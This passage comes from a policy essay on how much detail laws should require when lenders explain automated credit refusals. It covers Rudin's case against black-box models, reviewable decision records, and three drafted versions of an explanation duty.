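Górski would add a justification to the list. He calls it "regulatory fiction" when a company meets the law on paper with technical details that consumers can't use. He thinks the guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorsed are a better starting point. Under them, a company would explain which categories of data it uses, why these are pertinent, how it builds a profile and why the profile is relevant to the decision. A bank would then have to explain why time at an address helps predict repayment, which the applicant wouldn't learn from SHAP or an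 Explanation Card. However, a bank could justify a factor well even if it had no effect on this refusal, so the list would still need a duty of accuracy.

### Restricting opaque models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that explaining black box models instead of replacing them would probably perpetuate bad practices. Rudin's proposed remedy, as described in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), was to bar anyone from using a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without first proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make these decisions.

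Read literally, this rule comes close to banning black-box models, since a lender can't test every possible interpretable model. A more workable version would require the lender to test a reasonable selection of interpretable models and show the regulator how much accuracy it would lose by using one. The regulator would still have to decide how large a loss justifies using a black box.

Financial regulators have reasons to be cautious about such a rule. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, accepts that regulators may have to trade some explainability for better performance, with adequate safeguards. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, notes in its summary that existing rules, applied strictly, effectively prohibit the most advanced models and may deprive banks of better ways to manage risk. For calculating how much capital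 a bank needs, BIS suggests limiting complex models to certain kinds of risk, or setting a minimum that applies even if the models produce a lower figure.

Lenders could use a similar safeguard. A bank could let a complex model approve people whom a simple model would refuse, but never refuse people whom the simple model would approve. An applicant who followed advice based on the simple model would then get the loan whatever the complex model's score, provided the bank hadn't changed the simple model. The disadvantage is that the bank would lend to some people whom only the complex model would have identified as bad risks.

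Witzel and colleagues propose "no-go" zones, uses for which companies could not rely on post-hoc explanations. They also suggest considering mandatory audit trails and independent certification where the stakes are high. As an alternative to post-hoc methods, they promote their company's technique, which typically selects three to seven important inputs before anyone builds the model. They argue that the model is then interpretable whatever algorithm it uses, but knowing the inputs doesn't show how the model combines them. The two banks in the earlier SHAP example used only two inputs each, and the same explanation fitted both even though they treated applicants differently.

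A narrower restriction seems better for lending. A bank could use a post-hoc method to write its letters but could not cite the method's output as proof that the letters were accurate. It would also have to run the tests described earlier for auditors with query access, and keep the results. These tests would catch the most obvious errors with little effort.

### Reviewing the whole decision

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still repeat an error in the input data. If a clerk records two missed payments instead of one, the explanation will correctly show how the model treated two missed payments. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, therefore want organisations to keep records that let others review the whole process, including what people did before and after the model ran.

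The idea comes from English administrative law. Courts reviewing an official's decision mostly ask whether the official followed a proper process, not whether the result was right. For example, the official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Officials have no general duty to give reasons. A reviewer can apply the same test to an automated decision by looking at the factors its designers chose, the training data and the inputs, without following the model's calculations.

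Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. A bank's records might include:

- Commissioning: why the bank wanted the system, what risks it identified, and whether its contract lets it audit the supplier
- Model building: where the data came from, which measures stood in for things the bank couldn't observe, and how it tested the model
- Decision-making: the inputs and output, what the loan officer saw, and what the officer did with it
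- Investigation: who audited the system, what they found, and what the bank disclosed

The records have to describe what actually happened. A manual that tells loan officers to reconsider every score is poor evidence that anyone did.

This approach also relieves applicants of some of the work. Cobbe and colleagues object that explanations often leave individuals to understand and challenge a system they had little choice but to accept. But somebody still has to read the records, and New York City's experience suggests that an authority may not do so. Recording everything would also be expensive, create privacy risks and bury the useful facts, so Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording only what is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the likely reviewer.

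Records would be a poor substitute for an explanation, though. They could show that the bank had approved, tested and supervised its model properly, but an applicant would still not know whether the address or the missed payment had led to the refusal. Lenders should both keep records and explain their decisions. The work would overlap, since checking an explanation already requires the inputs and the model version.

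### Would more detail backfire?

Companies can tick boxes under vague rules too, although this is a common worry about detailed ones. BEUC warns that without clear guidelines Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation", and the Austrian credit agency was answering a broadly worded duty when it told a man that each variable could be positive, negative or neutral. Requiring specific figures makes an empty answer harder to write, but it can't make companies care whether the applicant understands the answer.

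Companies could also game the rules by picking whichever accurate explanation makes them look best. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines this practice relative to a specification of acceptable explanations, fixed without regard to the results, so nobody can say that a company has cherry-picked until someone has set the specification. Detailed requirements therefore make gaming easier to identify. The specification could still be unfair, because a company that writes its own can build its preferences into it.

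Rules can also become outdated. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's claim to be future-proof an illusion and argues that the law should include ways to track its effects and adjust. This is a good reason to put calculation methods in guidance with a review date, but a weak reason not to require accuracy. The US duty to give reasons has lasted through the change from paper scorecards to neural networks. Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 rule removed one of Regulation B's tests for discrimination but left the regulation's notice requirements in place.

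More detail can also make explanations too long to use. The sample loan card is short enough for a letter, but the full SHAP card, which the researchers designed for doctors, needs a separate chart for each input. Giving the applicant a plain letter and the calculation to whoever checks it, as suggested earlier, would avoid this.

Critics of the AI Act oppose adding any requirements because they think it already demands too much of high-risk systems. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm imagines a maths teacher who builds a tool that sets homework to match each student's quiz results. Grimm made a version in 20 minutes, but the Act would classify it as high-risk. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that an American entrepreneur with a tool for personalised lessons was staying out of Europe because he thought it would soon be illegal there. The Act would regulate such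 a tool, not ban it, but that may not reassure a small company.

These examples are good arguments for narrowing the high-risk categories or reducing what small providers must do. They are less relevant to explanations, because weekly homework seldom has the legal or similarly significant effects that Article 86 requires. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* finds that the Act over-regulates some areas and under-regulates others, and argues that the Act's existing tools are enough to correct this. The EU could therefore reduce the teacher's obligations and increase the bank's.

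Raposo, who also thinks the Act demands too much, makes an argument that partly supports more detail. Raposo argues that uncertain and complex rules favour companies with the lawyers, money and time to deal with them, and that a standard that works in one sector may mean almost nothing in another. A small lender might find it cheaper to fill in a template written for loan refusals than to pay for advice on the meaning of "main elements". But the template would have to remove some of that uncertainty, not just add another document.

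### One duty at three levels of detail

The same duty can vary widely depending on how much detail a legislature specifies. In the earlier credit example, the applicant scored 44 and needed 60. Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost 8 points for a missed payment, 7 for a short time at the address and 1 for income.

**Broad:** *The lender must give a refused applicant a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision.*

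An auditor could test whether the bank replied and whether ordinary readers understood the letter. But the bank could write that the score was too low, or that income was a main element because every score depends on it. The auditor might consider both answers poor but would have no agreed test for rejecting them.

**Intermediate:** *Within a month of a refusal, the lender must tell the applicant which data it used and which factors did most to keep the score below that of applicants it only just approved. This account must be accurate. The lender must keep the data, the model and the letter for three years.*

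The auditor could now check the date, compare the data with the application and rerun the model. A letter that listed only income would fail, and one that listed the missed payment and the address would pass. Auditors might disagree about a letter that listed only the missed payment, because the address mattered almost as much.

**Detailed:** *The lender must replace the applicant's value for each factor, one at a time, with the average for everyone who scored 60 in the previous year, and rerun the model. It must list every factor whose replacement raises the score by at least 5 points, with the number of points, largest first.*

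The letter must list the missed payment with 8 points and the address with 7, in that order, and it fails if a number or the order is wrong. Any two auditors with the records should now agree on whether it passes.

But suppose the bank switches to a model that takes 16 points off anyone who has missed a payment or moved in the past two years. This applicant has done both, so replacing either factor alone doesn't change the score, and replacing income still adds only 1 point. The bank could follow the detailed rule and still send a letter that gives no reasons. That letter would not satisfy the intermediate version, because the missed payment and the recent move clearly explain the refusal.

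The best arrangement would therefore put the intermediate version in the law and the detailed one in guidance, as one accepted way to comply. If a lender followed the guidance, its letter would be presumed accurate, and an auditor could rebut this by rerunning the model. When the method failed, as it would here, the regulator could revise it without waiting for new legislation. Regulation B already works roughly this way. Its official comments describe two accepted methods, and lenders also have a duty of accuracy.
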